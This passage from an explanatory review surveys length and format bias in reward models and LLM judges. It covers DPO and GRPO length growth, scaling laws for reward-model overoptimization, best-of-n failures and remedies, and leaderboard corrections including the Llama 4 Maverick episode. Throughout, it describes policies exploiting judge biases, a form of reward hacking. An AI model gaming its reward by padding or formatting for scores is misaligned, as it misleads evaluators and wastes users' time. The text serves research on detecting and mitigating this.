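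Preferred answers in the dialogue data average 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7. For the summaries, the averages are 37.9 and 35.2. After DPO, the policies' answers were about twice as long on average, well beyond the typical length of either the preferred or the rejected answers. A policy that only imitated the preferred answers would not produce answers this long.

Park and colleagues explain the overshoot with DPO's implicit reward, the log-ratio in its loss that measures how much more probable training has made an answer. The implicit reward had little or no correlation with length on answers from the training data, but length explained 30 to 46 percent of its variation on the tuned policy's own answers. A developer who checked only the training data would therefore have seen little or no length bias.

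However, part of this correlation may be arithmetic. The implicit reward is a sum over the tokens of an answer. On text from the tuned policy, each token adds a positive amount on average, because the average is a KL divergence, which can't be negative. Longer answers would therefore get more implicit reward even if the policy had no preference for length. The policies' long answers are better evidence of such a preference than the correlation is.

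To fix this, they subtracted α × length from the reward in the KL-penalized objective and repeated the DPO derivation. Z(x) cancels as before, but the length terms remain because the two answers differ in length. This gives the same loss that Liu, Zhou and colleagues later used in their iterative runs.

The penalty kept answers close to the starting model's length. It had no statistically significant effect on GPT-4's overall preferences, but at equal average length the penalized policies did close to 20 percent better on the dialogues and 15 percent better on the summaries. This is a fairly strong result because GPT-4 tends to favour long answers. In 2024, *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* reported another change to the loss that cut length by 10 to 40 percent while improving performance.

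The penalty also changed how training progressed. On the dialogues, ordinary DPO nearly doubled the length of answers within the first tenth of an epoch. Its win rate peaked there, and further training only made answers longer and moved the model further from the reference model. With the penalty, the win rate rose steadily over two epochs and ended higher, with answers about half as long. Park and colleagues suspect that ordinary DPO quickly learns to exploit the judge's bias toward long answers and then fails to learn anything harder.

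#### Overoptimization with a length penalty

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that a length penalty doesn't stop DPO from making answers worse, which suggests that length isn't the whole problem. They trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the Reddit summaries, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, at seven settings of β. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

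As policies moved further from the reference model, win rates rose and then fell. Runs with a weak KL penalty often did best after a quarter of one pass through the training data. Adding the length penalty to the 2.8-billion-parameter model changed the shape of the curve, but the decline remained and may have become worse. The penalized version also had a lower win rate than the ordinary one when the policy stayed close to the reference model.

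Their explanation is that preference pairs don't fully determine the policy. Take a prompt with three possible answers, all equally likely at the start. The data contain two comparisons: the first answer wins one, and the second wins the other. DPO's loss depends only on the ratio between those two answers' probabilities, and it is lowest when they are equal. A policy that splits its probability between the two achieves the lowest loss, but so does one that gives each the same tiny probability and nearly everything to the third answer, which was never judged. Real preference data cover a tiny fraction of the possible answers, and a length penalty corrects only one of the ways a policy can drift.

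Rafailov and colleagues measured how well length explained the implicit reward on the policies' own answers. It explained much more for the 1-billion-parameter model than for the two larger ones, and more when the KL penalty was strong. They suggest that a model relies on simple features when it has little capacity or when the penalty keeps it close to the reference model. The arithmetic effect described above could account for some of the difference between sizes, because the smallest model drifted furthest. It can't easily account for the effect of the KL penalty, because a strong penalty reduces what each token adds, which should weaken the correlation.

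### Length bias in current judges and reward models

The best reward models' scores now correlate much less with length than those of 2023 models did. Fein and colleagues used five reward models to score 64 answers to each of several hundred AlpacaEval prompts. The absolute correlation between length and score within a prompt averaged 0.10, compared with 0.55 to 0.72 for Singhal and colleagues' reward models. On GSM8K, removing the length signal raised best-of-64 accuracy only from 62.1 to 62.8 percent, so the remaining bias did little harm there. Lamparth and colleagues report that penalizing length can shift the problem to overconfidence.

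Chat models used as judges still pick longer text. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four judges preferred the longer of two summaries in about 74 percent of the pairs they decided. The researchers then made the summarizing models revise their drafts to a fixed word count, which cut the average gap between winner and loser from 13 or 14 words to about one. The longer summary still won 57 percent of the time. A one-word difference can hardly explain that, so much of the remaining preference probably comes from content. Content may also explain some of the original 74 percent, since revising a summary changes more than its length.

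Such a preference can carry over into training. *RLAR* (2026) reports that policies trained with GPT-5 as the judge wrote answers 30 percent longer than policies whose rewards came partly from fixed rules. Process reward models, which score each step of a solution instead of the whole answer, also favor length. *CoLD* (2025) reports that lengthening individual steps without changing their content or logic consistently raised their scores.

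#### Reasoning models and checkable answers

Reasoning models write long chains of thought before answering, and developers often train them with a program that checks the final answer. Responses can grow longer during this training, and Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, traced part of this growth to the training formula. Because no learned judge is involved, the growth can look like a sign that the model is learning to think harder.

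The formula is part of GRPO, a relative of PPO that samples a group of answers to each question and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. GRPO divides each answer's contribution to the update by the answer's length. If two wrong answers each earn a penalty of 1, each token receives a penalty of 0.01 in a 100-token answer but only 0.001 in a 1,000-token answer. Training therefore discourages long wrong answers less than short ones, so wrong answers get longer. Among correct answers, the same division favours shorter ones.

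Liu, Chen and colleagues removed this division, along with a second one that gave extra weight to very easy and very hard questions. They compared the original and corrected formulas on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. With both, answers grew longer as the reward rose, but with the original they kept growing after the reward levelled off. The corrected formula largely prevented this and made wrong answers substantially shorter, without a loss of accuracy.

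They found the same division by length in five open-source implementations of PPO, although PPO's published formula doesn't contain it. Singhal and colleagues used one of the five, TRL, so the error may have contributed to their results. It is unlikely to be the main cause, because PPO against the harmlessness reward model did not lengthen answers.

Whether dividing by length makes answers longer or shorter depends on the algorithm. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) examines GSPO, which keeps the division but computes its updates from the probability of a whole answer instead of individual tokens. Correct answers dominate GSPO's updates, so the division tends to make answers shorter.

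A model's wrong answers can also be longer than its right ones without the formula being flawed. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) reports this pattern in a small Qwen3 model trained with GRPO. The division by length would produce it, but models also write more on harder attempts, which are more likely to fail. *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026) separates length from difficulty by comparing chains of thought that follow the same plan at different lengths. In ordinary samples from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the correlation between length and accuracy was −0.25. With the plan held fixed, the relationship almost disappeared for every independently trained reasoning model in the study. On GSM8K, extra length improved the accuracy of some models without reasoning training by up to 8 percentage points, but it did not help them on the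 harder MATH problems. Elaborating on a step or restating it never distinguished successful attempts from failures.

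## When more selection makes answers worse

To find the point where optimization starts to make answers worse, researchers have to measure true quality repeatedly as optimization pressure increases. Collecting that many human judgements is expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model in place of human judges. Most later work on the subject builds on their experiment.

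This gold reward model had 6 billion parameters and came from OpenAI's InstructGPT project. The researchers used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels and used them as proxies. They then optimized a GPT-3 policy against each proxy, by best-of-n sampling or PPO, and recorded the proxy and gold scores. The proxy score kept climbing, while the gold score rose at first and then fell.

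### How the gold score rises and falls

Gao and colleagues measured optimization by how far the policy had moved from its starting point. Their measure, d, is the square root of the KL divergence. For best-of-n, the divergence depends only on n. An answer that outscores a share u of the policy's answers is n × u^(n−1) times as likely to come out of best-of-n as out of a single draw. Averaging the logarithm of that ratio over the winning answers gives

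KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The formula is exact if no two answers tie, and an upper bound otherwise. It gives 0.6 for n = 4, 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10 for n = 60,000.

Two simple curves fitted the gold scores well:

best-of-n: gold reward = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d × (α − β × log d)

The researchers fitted α and β separately for each method and proxy. Roughly, α sets how fast the gold reward rises and β sets how strongly the proxy's errors reduce it. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak for best-of-n at d = α/(2β), where the gold reward is α²/(4β), and the peak for reinforcement learning at d = exp(α/β − 1).

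Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25. Best-of-n then peaks at d = 2, or a pool of about 150 answers. If a better reward model halves β, the peak is twice as high, but reaching it takes a pool of about 24 million. These numbers are invented, but they show why a modest improvement in a reward model can eliminate overoptimization at any pool size a developer could afford.

The researchers chose the form of the best-of-n curve using pools of up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results well in an experiment with pools of up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β. More training data also helped, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Training four times on the same comparisons didn't help. A larger policy gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

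PPO needed a much larger KL divergence from the initial policy than best-of-n for the same improvement, so KL divergence is a poor way to compare the two methods. Their curves looked much more alike when gold reward was plotted against proxy reward, and PPO reached a higher peak gold reward.

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, adding a KL penalty to PPO raised the proxy score at any given divergence but not the gold score. The penalty only made training settle earlier, which a developer could also achieve by stopping the run early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to their settings.

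#### Why the curve turns down

Gao and colleagues suspect that the gold score falls because the proxies fail on answers unlike those they were trained on. If longer answers are always better in the training data, a reward model may score longer answers higher without limit, and optimization then pushes length past the point where it helps. The team had seen optimized policies in the same setting write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones. Ordinary noise can't explain the fall. If the proxy score were the gold score plus independent noise, both following bell curves, the noise would make selection less efficient, but the gold score would still keep rising.

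The gold reward model, which stands in for the truth, also makes errors. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", best-of-n returned "A sponge" from a pool of 10 answers, an answer about a tornado from a pool of 100, and one about a pothole from a pool of 30,000. The gold model scored the incorrect pothole answer at 0.55 and the correct sponge answer at 0.48.

The experiment detects only the errors that a proxy does not share with the gold model, so it may miss much of the harm from format bias. The gold model was trained on human preferences, and if it scored lists higher, every added list counted as an improvement.

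Gao and colleagues also calculated the effect of retraining the reward model on fresh comparisons during training. If α and β stay the same, k rounds of retraining raise the final gold reward by β × d × log k. The online iterative DPO runs described earlier got fresh answers in each round but kept the same reward model, so they would not have had this benefit. DPO without a separate reward model shows a similar rise and fall, as the section "Training on length alone" describes.

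### How much optimization the data can support

More comparisons make a better proxy, but Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how much better. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one. For M comparisons and a KL budget of K, the achievable gain in true quality grows like the square root of min(log M, K). The upper limit in their simplified model is approximately

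gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(log(pM), K))

Here σ is the spread in true quality between answers, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt.

The formula combines two limits, one set by the budget K and the other by the data. The best of m draws from a bell curve is typically about √(2 log m) standard deviations above the average. A budget of K allows a choice among roughly e^K answers, so the first limit is about √(2K) standard deviations. The second limit arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which only a share p are relevant to the prompt, and the labels contain no information about the rest.

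K should therefore grow in step with log(pM). For best-of-n, K is about log n − 1, so the pool should grow roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons. A developer with ten times as much data can use a pool about ten times as large. A smaller pool leaves some of the information in the data unused, while a larger one makes selection rely on score differences that the data don't support.

Returns diminish severely in either case. Doubling the limit set by the data requires quadrupling the logarithm. If we take p as 1 for simplicity, a developer with 1,000 comparisons would need about a trillion to double the limit.

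The formula gives an upper limit, but in the paper's model, quality need not fall once a policy reaches it. The proxy score there is an answer's expected quality given the comparisons. Expected proxy reward therefore equals expected true quality, and a larger KL budget can't lower it. Quality falls only if the reward model is more confident in some high scores than its data justify. This is a good reason to lower the scores of answers for which the reward model has little relevant data.

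To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They evaluated each proxy on 128 prompts with 8,192 answers each and recorded the highest gold reward it reached at any pool size. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2 percent of the variation in this peak, compared with 80.3 percent for √M and 57.1 percent for M.

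A curve based on plain log M did almost as well, at 99.0 percent, and did slightly better when the labels were noisy. Tests on the two larger proxies favoured √(log M). The evidence for steeply diminishing returns is therefore much stronger than the evidence for the exact formula. The researchers used the gold scores to find each peak, so a developer without a measure of true quality would not know where to stop.

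### Best-of-n depends on the top of the ranking

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, explain how a reward model can look good on average and still make best-of-n worse. Take all the answers that a policy might give to a prompt and rank them by proxy score, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. Let Q(u) be the average true quality of answers at rank u. The average quality of the answers that best-of-n returns is then

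V(n) = ∫ Q(u) × n × u^(n−1) du, with u running from 0 to 1

The weight n × u^(n−1), the same ratio used to derive the KL formula, concentrates at the top of the ranking as n grows. The share of the weight above the 99th percentile is about 4 percent with a pool of 4, 47 percent with a pool of 64, and 92 percent with a pool of 256.

Suppose a reward model's scores are unrelated to correctness, except that answers in the top 1 percent by score are correct only 20 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for all others. The policy's average accuracy is still 59.6 percent. Only about one random pair in 50 includes an answer from the top 1 percent, so a benchmark of random pairs would barely reveal the problem. But best-of-64 would be correct only 41 percent of the time.

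Gui and colleagues prove that best-of-n can get worse only if Q falls somewhere as the score rises. If Q rises and then falls, V(n) either rises and then falls or falls from the start. Where Q starts to fall determines the pool size at which a developer would notice. Best-of-n mostly picks answers from the top 1/n of the ranking, so a defect in the top 0.1% has little effect until pools approach 1,000 answers. A test with 32 answers per prompt therefore can't show that a pool of 1,000 is safe.

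#### Four kinds of error

Whether Q eventually falls depends on how often the reward model makes very large errors. Suppose a correct answer has a true quality of 1 and a wrong answer has a true quality of 0, and the score is the quality plus a random error. The table shows how much each score multiplies the odds that the answer is correct, for errors of roughly unit size. "Heavy-tailed" errors follow Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, in which very large values are much more common than under a bell curve.

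| Score | Gaussian | Laplace | Heavy-tailed | Gaussian, twice as wide on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.5 | 2.7 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 90 | 2.7 | 2.2 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 13,000 | 2.7 | 1.5 | almost 0 |

A wrong answer needs an error of 10 to score 10, while a correct one needs an error of 9. If errors follow a Gaussian distribution, an error of 9 is thousands of times more common than an error of 10. An extreme score is therefore strong evidence of a correct answer, and best-of-n keeps improving, though very slowly.

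If a reward model's errors follow a Laplace distribution, larger errors become rarer by the same factor with each extra point. Past a certain score, a higher score is no further evidence of a better answer, so the benefit of sampling more answers levels off.

When the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, answer quality rises and then falls as the pool grows. An error of 10 is nearly as common as an error of 9, so an extreme score usually means that the reward model has made a large error. As the pool keeps growing, the quality of the selected answer falls back toward that of a randomly chosen one. If half of the answers are correct and the errors are those in the table, the best pool size is 11. In simulations with somewhat heavier tails, raising the correlation between score and quality from 0.5 to 0.95 increased the best pool size only from 12 to 32.

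In the most worrying case, shown in the last column, the reward model's errors follow bell curves but vary more on wrong answers, so wrong answers get most of the extreme scores. With a large enough pool, best-of-n does worse than picking an answer at random. In one simulation of this kind, the reward model ranked 83 percent of pairs correctly, but quality still fell once the pool exceeded 32 answers.

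### Failures on real answers

The same researchers looked for such failures in PPE, a public collection with 32 answers to each prompt from four chat models. They tested 13 reward models on five tasks that a program can check: mathematics, science questions, general knowledge, Python programming and following instructions. In 59 of the 65 combinations of model and task, the highest-scoring eighth of the answers was at least as accurate as the average answer. In the other six, all in programming, it was less accurate. In this table, ranking accuracy is how often the reward model scored a correct program above an incorrect one.

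| Reward model | Ranking accuracy | Best pool size | Points of accuracy lost by n = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-7B | 53.7% | 2 | 5.9 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 51.4% | 2 | 4.3 |
| Starling-7B | 38.7% | 1 | 16.5 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 46.4% | 1 | 4.5 |
| InternLM2-7B | 45.2% | 1 | 17.1 |
| Nemotron-340B | 47.7% | 1 | 7.6 |

A best pool size of 1 means any selection made answers worse. The evidence is weaker for Skywork-Llama-8B and InternLM2-1.8B, whose losses could be due to chance.

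Four of the six reward models ranked programs worse than chance, and the other two were barely better. Across all 65 combinations, ordinary ranking accuracy predicted where a smaller pool would help about as well as the new measure based on the top of the ranking (0.972 versus 0.983, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). The theory shows that a reward model can rank well on average and still rank the top answers badly, but in these data, average accuracy on programming questions would have been enough to reveal these defects.

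In a controlled test with larger pools, Gui and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct write 256 answers to each of 500 MATH problems and 1,319 GSM8K problems. Four reward models then scored the answers. When the reward models received the question and answer in the usual way, none of the eight combinations of reward model and dataset showed a statistically clear decline.

Accuracy declined in one case when the reward models received only the answers, without the questions. On MATH, the accuracy of the answers that Tulu-3 8B selected peaked at a pool of 4 and was 6 points lower at 256, with a 95 percent interval of 3.2 to 8.8 points. The decline may have occurred because the answer was placed in the user's side of the conversation, where Tulu normally receives a question. The missing question alone probably doesn't explain it, since replacing the question with "[Question omitted]" in an otherwise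 normal conversation produced no clear decline. A bias toward long answers doesn't explain it either, because the top answers were shorter than the rest.

Yu and colleagues found far more deterioration outside programming. With the same policy and reward model as in their GSM8K test, accuracy on MATH problems fell from a peak of 11.5 percent to 8.5 percent at a pool size of 512. On BigBench-Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3 to 1.7 percent. Accuracy on GSM8K also declined with newer reward models from the Skywork-V2 series. One of these was apparently the same 1-billion-parameter model for which Gui and colleagues found no clear decline on GSM8K, though the two studies used different policies and maximum pool sizes.

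The 1.7 percent score may exaggerate the loss of reasoning ability, because guessing would score much higher on the many multiple-choice questions in BigBench-Hard. More likely, many of the selected answers did not state their result in the form the grading program required. The laundry answer described earlier had this fault. It makes an answer worse for a user who needs that form, but it is a different failure from bad reasoning.

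### What this means for format bias

These results make format bias look less dangerous than the minimal pairs might suggest. Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models, including ArmoRM, which almost always prefers bold text, and OffsetBias, which strongly prefers lists. Neither showed a failure on any of the five tasks. Evidently, a strong format preference between answers with the same content needn't reduce accuracy when the content also differs, at least with pools of up to 32 answers.

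This is consistent with the theory, since a fixed bonus for bold text cannot produce the huge errors that make an extreme score uninformative. A bonus that keeps growing with length or the number of list items is more dangerous, because an answer can always be longer or have more items. PPE includes a deliberately crude scorer that rewards only length. The answers it scored highest were less accurate than average on all five tasks, so length does harm when it is the only thing rewarded.

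The programming failures do involve surface features. Among incorrect programs, those that the six reward models scored highest were about 13 percent longer than the others. They were more likely to contain a description of what the program does and to come with explanatory prose, but they included fewer examples and tests. The study didn't establish that these differences caused the high scores.

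Tasks with checkable answers may still understate the harm. The checking program gives a correct answer full marks however much padding surrounds it, so the score ignores the time a user wastes reading the padding. The difference between a correct and an incorrect answer is also large, which makes it easier for a reward model to detect. Two replies to a request for advice may differ only slightly in quality, so a small bonus for formatting can determine which one scores higher.

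Formatting probably also varies less in these tests. Solutions to mathematics problems tend to follow a standard layout, whereas an answer about a career change could be two paragraphs or 15 bullet points. The shift toward bold text and lists under best-of-n appeared on general prompts like the career question, and nobody has measured true quality alongside that shift. The rarity of failures on checkable tasks is good evidence that best-of-n with a current reward model seldom ruins accuracy, but much weaker evidence about whether selection makes ordinary chat answers better to read.

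### Remedies at selection time and what they cost

#### Limiting the pool

The simplest remedy is to draw fewer answers, which also saves computation. Gui and colleagues chose the number of answers using half of the prompts and tested it on the other half. They drew 32 answers unless the four highest-scoring ones were less accurate than average, in which case they used the number that had worked best. This raised accuracy by 9.2 points in the six failing combinations, compared with always drawing 32. The average gain across all 65 combinations was 0.85 points, because most needed no limit.

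Checking whether a reward model selects better answers requires a set of answers whose true quality is known, and developers may need a new set whenever they change the policy. Among Llama-3-8B's programs, the ones Eurus scored highest were 13 points more accurate than average, but among Claude 3 Haiku's, they were about 13 points less accurate. For open-ended questions, the quality labels have to come from people or from another judge that may share the reward model's formatting biases.

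#### Hedged selection

A developer can also keep the large pool without always choosing the highest-scoring answer. Soft best-of-n picks answer i with probability proportional to exp(λ × score of i). If λ is zero, every answer is equally likely, and as λ grows the method approaches ordinary best-of-n. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* introduces HedgeTune, a procedure that uses a sample of answers with known quality to find the best λ or the best n.

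In a simulation with 60,000 answers to one prompt, the researchers made higher scores correspond to lower quality only among the top 5 percent of answers. Once the pool reached about 50 answers, soft best-of-n with a well-chosen λ achieved about 10 percent more true reward than ordinary best-of-n. They also trained small proxy reward models on labels from a larger reward model, deliberately adding noise to a quarter of the labels. Where overoptimization appeared, hedging kept the true reward near its peak.

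The paper presents Best-of-Poisson, a variant with only one setting. It draws a random number of answers for each prompt and returns the highest-scoring one. This comes very close to the exact solution of the KL-penalized objective without training.

HedgeTune assumes that true quality has at most one turning point as selection increases. Gui and colleagues prove this only for cases where Q itself has at most one turning point. A mixture of easy and hard prompts can produce several, and HedgeTune could then choose the wrong one. In Gui and colleagues' comparison on the six failing combinations, a version of soft best-of-n gained 9.2 points, the same as limiting the pool.

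Neither remedy targets formatting specifically. In soft best-of-n, a format bonus of b multiplies an answer's odds of selection by exp(λ × b), as does a quality advantage of the same size. Lowering λ weakens both effects, but a format bonus still counts as much as an equal quality advantage. Users get fewer unnecessary lists, but they also lose some of the benefit of selecting for quality.

#### Pessimistic scoring

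Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) argue in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that raising n both helps and hurts best-of-n sampling. A larger pool is more likely to contain a good answer, but it also makes selection depend more on the reward model. Best-of-n can make an answer up to n times as likely as it was under the policy, including an answer that the reward model badly overrates. In the worst case, the resulting loss grows in proportion to √n × ε, where ε is the reward model's typical error on the policy's ordinary answers, so going from a pool of 4 to a pool of 64 multiplies the loss by four.

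Their alternative, Inference-Time Pessimism, uses a second setting to control how much the reward model's scores influence selection. It discards answers below a threshold and accepts each of the others with a probability that rises linearly with its score, so the highest-scoring answer has only a limited advantage. Huang and colleagues prove that performance then never drops below a fixed level, however large the pool. The method may need somewhat more samples than best-of-n, and the ideal setting depends on the reward model's error, which a developer usually doesn't know. Yu and colleagues consider the method too conservative because it struggled to beat best-of-n when the pool size for best-of-n was well chosen.

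Yu and colleagues instead lower the scores of individual answers that look unfamiliar. They train a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal signals on the policy's typical answers. The network makes larger errors on unusual answers, so its error serves as a warning:

adjusted score = reward − λ × prediction error

On GSM8K, selection with the adjusted score peaked at 82.6 percent and was still at 81.1 percent with 512 answers, compared with 71.5 percent for the reward model alone. The faulty laundry answer dropped from first to 996th out of 1,000. The method requires training the extra network and running two more computations per answer, which can run in parallel with the scoring.

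On harder tasks, the penalty worked better without the reward model. On BigBench-Hard with 512 answers, using the penalty alone, which picks the most familiar-looking answer, gave 22.1 percent accuracy. Combining the penalty with the reward gave 11.0 percent, and the reward alone gave 1.7 percent.

This kind of pessimism, like a KL penalty, is poorly suited to correcting format bias because chat models already use bold text and lists often. A network trained on their ordinary answers would not flag either as unusual.

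#### Ensembles

A developer can also score each answer with several reward models and use the average or, for extra caution, the lowest score. An answer then has to score well with all of them, which removes errors that only one of them makes. Scoring takes more compute with each added model. *Helping or Herding?* concluded that ensembles mitigate reward hacking without eliminating it. Format bias is likely to remain, because reward models trained on the same preference data tend to learn the same slight bias toward bold text, and averaging their scores doesn't remove a bias they share.

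## Formatting and the ranking of chatbots on public leaderboards

A company may train dozens of versions of a chatbot and release the one that does best on a public leaderboard. This amounts to best-of-n sampling over whole models, with the leaderboard as the reward model. If the leaderboard's judges favour long answers and lists, the company will tend to release a version that writes them.

AlpacaEval uses a chat model as its judge, while Chatbot Arena (later LMArena, now Arena) relies on users' votes. In 2024 the maintainers of both concluded that style was affecting their rankings, and both used a regression to correct for it.

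### AlpacaEval and the correction for length

For each AlpacaEval prompt, GPT-4 Turbo estimates the probability that a chatbot's answer is better than GPT-4 Turbo's own baseline answer. The chatbot's win rate is the average of these probabilities. The designers originally did not correct for length and style because they had found similar biases in people. But Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) report in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* that once the benchmark became a leaderboard, developers could exploit GPT-4's biases in ways that would probably not have worked on people.

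Exploiting these biases took no training. GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own ordinary answers was 22.9 percent when the researchers told it to be as concise as possible and 64.3 percent when they asked for as much detail as possible. The same request for detail raised Claude 2.1's win rate from 15.7 to 24.4 percent, above the 15.8 percent of a 2023 version of GPT-4 answering normally.

The correction starts with a logistic regression that predicts the judge's choices:

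log-odds of winning = model term + w × tanh(length difference / its standard deviation) + prompt term

The model term measures how good the chatbot is relative to the baseline, and the prompt term accounts for differences in prompt difficulty. The tanh function flattens out, so extra length matters less when an answer is already much longer than the baseline's. Each chatbot has its own length weight, w. After fitting the regression, the researchers set the length difference to zero and recalculate the win rate.

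Suppose a chatbot's model term is −0.5 and its long answers typically add a length term of 0.8. If we ignore the prompt term, the judge prefers its answers 57 percent of the time. Removing the length term as well lowers this to 38 percent.

The correction narrowed GPT-4 Turbo's range from 22.9–64.3 percent to 41.9–51.6. It also rearranged the leaderboard of March 2024, as these examples show:

| Model | Average length (characters) | Raw win rate | Corrected win rate | Places gained |
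|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 1,140 | 15.8 | 30.2 | 20 |
| Mistral Large | 1,362 | 21.4 | 32.7 | 10 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 1,388 | 29.0 | 40.4 | 5 |
| Contextual-KTO-Mistral-PairRM | 2,521 | 33.2 | 29.7 | −8 |
| Snorkel-Mistral-PairRM-DPO, best of 16 | 2,616 | 34.9 | 30.0 | −8 |

Three models near the top of the table lost eight places each, and all three have PairRM, an open preference model, in their names. The Snorkel entry combined DPO with best-of-16 sampling. Dubois and colleagues note that open models tuned with RLHF lost the most, which would be expected if their developers had been exploiting the judge's bias toward longer answers.

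The corrected ranking also agreed better with Chatbot Arena's. Across 38 models, the rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although the improvement could be due to chance (p = 0.07). The Arena did not yet correct for style, so the closer agreement suggests that GPT-4's judgments favored long answers more than those of the Arena's users did.

Developers can game the correction too. Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except where an answer was much better than the baseline's and about as long. The regression then attributed the losses to the answers' short length, and the correction raised the win rate from 3.7 to 25.9 percent. Adding a penalty on w, which makes the regression attribute poor results to the model first, lowered the corrected rate to 12.2 percent.

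Claude 2.1 still gained five points from the request for detail after the correction. Some of that gain may reflect better answers, since detailed answers can be more useful. The benchmark is now mostly of historical interest. Klu's *What is AlpacaEval?* dates the benchmark's last official leaderboard to December 2024.

### Style control on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena uses the Bradley-Terry model to give each chatbot a single score based on its votes. In 2024, the small, cheap GPT-4o-mini ranked surprisingly high. Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena* examined its matchups with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and pointed to GPT-4o-mini's distinctive lists and line breaks, but also to Claude's excessive refusals.

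LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes style control, which the Arena's maintainers introduced in August 2024. Style control adds four features to the regression: length in tokens, number of Markdown lists, number of headers and number of bold elements.

log-odds that A beats B = score of A − score of B + sum of (weight × style difference)

For each feature, the style difference is (A − B)/(A + B), which LMSYS then normalizes. Dividing by the sum makes the difference proportional. Twenty extra tokens give 0.33 if the answers have 40 and 20 tokens, but only 0.02 if they have 520 and 500. Fitting the chatbots' scores and the style weights together gives each chatbot a score as if both answers had the same style. These are the fitted weights:

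| Features included | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Markdown only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

Length matters far more than the other features. If normalizing means dividing by the standard deviation, as it usually does, an answer that is one standard deviation longer wins 56 percent of contests between equal chatbots. An answer with one standard deviation more bold text wins 50.5 percent. GPT-4 Turbo, by comparison, chose the bold version in almost nine out of ten minimal pairs.

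Leaving length out more than triples the weight on lists, because that weight then includes some of the effect of the length that accompanies lists. The weight on length could likewise include the effect of something that LMSYS did not measure.

Style control changed these ranks, among others:

| Model | All prompts | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 → 4 | 2 → 1 |
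| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 → 6 | 4 → 3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 → 11 | 4 → 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 → 18 | 5 → 13 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 → 10 | 14 → 7 |

Several models share sixth place, so the scores there are close and a small change can move a model many ranks. A model's rank also depends on which features the correction covers. Claude 3 Opus rises to 14th when it covers only length, 8th when it covers only Markdown, and 10th when it covers both.

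In April 2025 the maintainers added another option, described in LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, that corrects for the number of emojis in an answer and how positive its tone is.

### A ranking by a debiased reward model

Zhang and colleagues tried a different correction, changing the judge. They ranked eight chatbots on the AlpacaEval prompts, first with a standard reward model and then with one they had trained to ignore bold text and lists.

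| Model | Standard reward model | Debiased reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 1 | 2 |
| OpenPipe MoA (GPT-4 Turbo) | 7 | 3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 5 | 4 |
| Llama 3 70B | 2 | 5 |
| Llama 3 8B, WPO version | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023) | 8 | 7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 6 | 8 |

All four Llama models fell and the other four rose. But a version of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 still ranked above GPT-4 Turbo, which is hard to believe. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the judge, which is built on Llama, tends to favour Llama models.

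That favouritism probably affected both rankings, so it doesn't explain why the Llama models fell. Noise might explain some of the smaller moves. The researchers used Elo ratings with a step size of 32, so a single comparison can shift a rating by up to 32 points, and they don't report margins of error. However, Claude 3 Opus rose under all three corrections, with GPT-4, Arena users and a reward model as judges.

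### Llama 4 Maverick

On April 5, 2025, Meta advertised Llama 4 Maverick with the leaderboard score of a different model, which it did not release. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) announced Maverick, whose weights anyone could download, and promoted its ratio of performance to cost, citing an "experimental chat version" that had scored 1417 on LMArena. According to *Llama’s Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*, that version ranked second, behind Gemini 2.5 Pro.

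Users soon noticed that the Arena version of Maverick behaved very differently from the one they had downloaded. LMArena then published more than 2,000 of the Arena version's contests. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) describes that version's answers as consistently longer and more formatted, with frequent emoticons.

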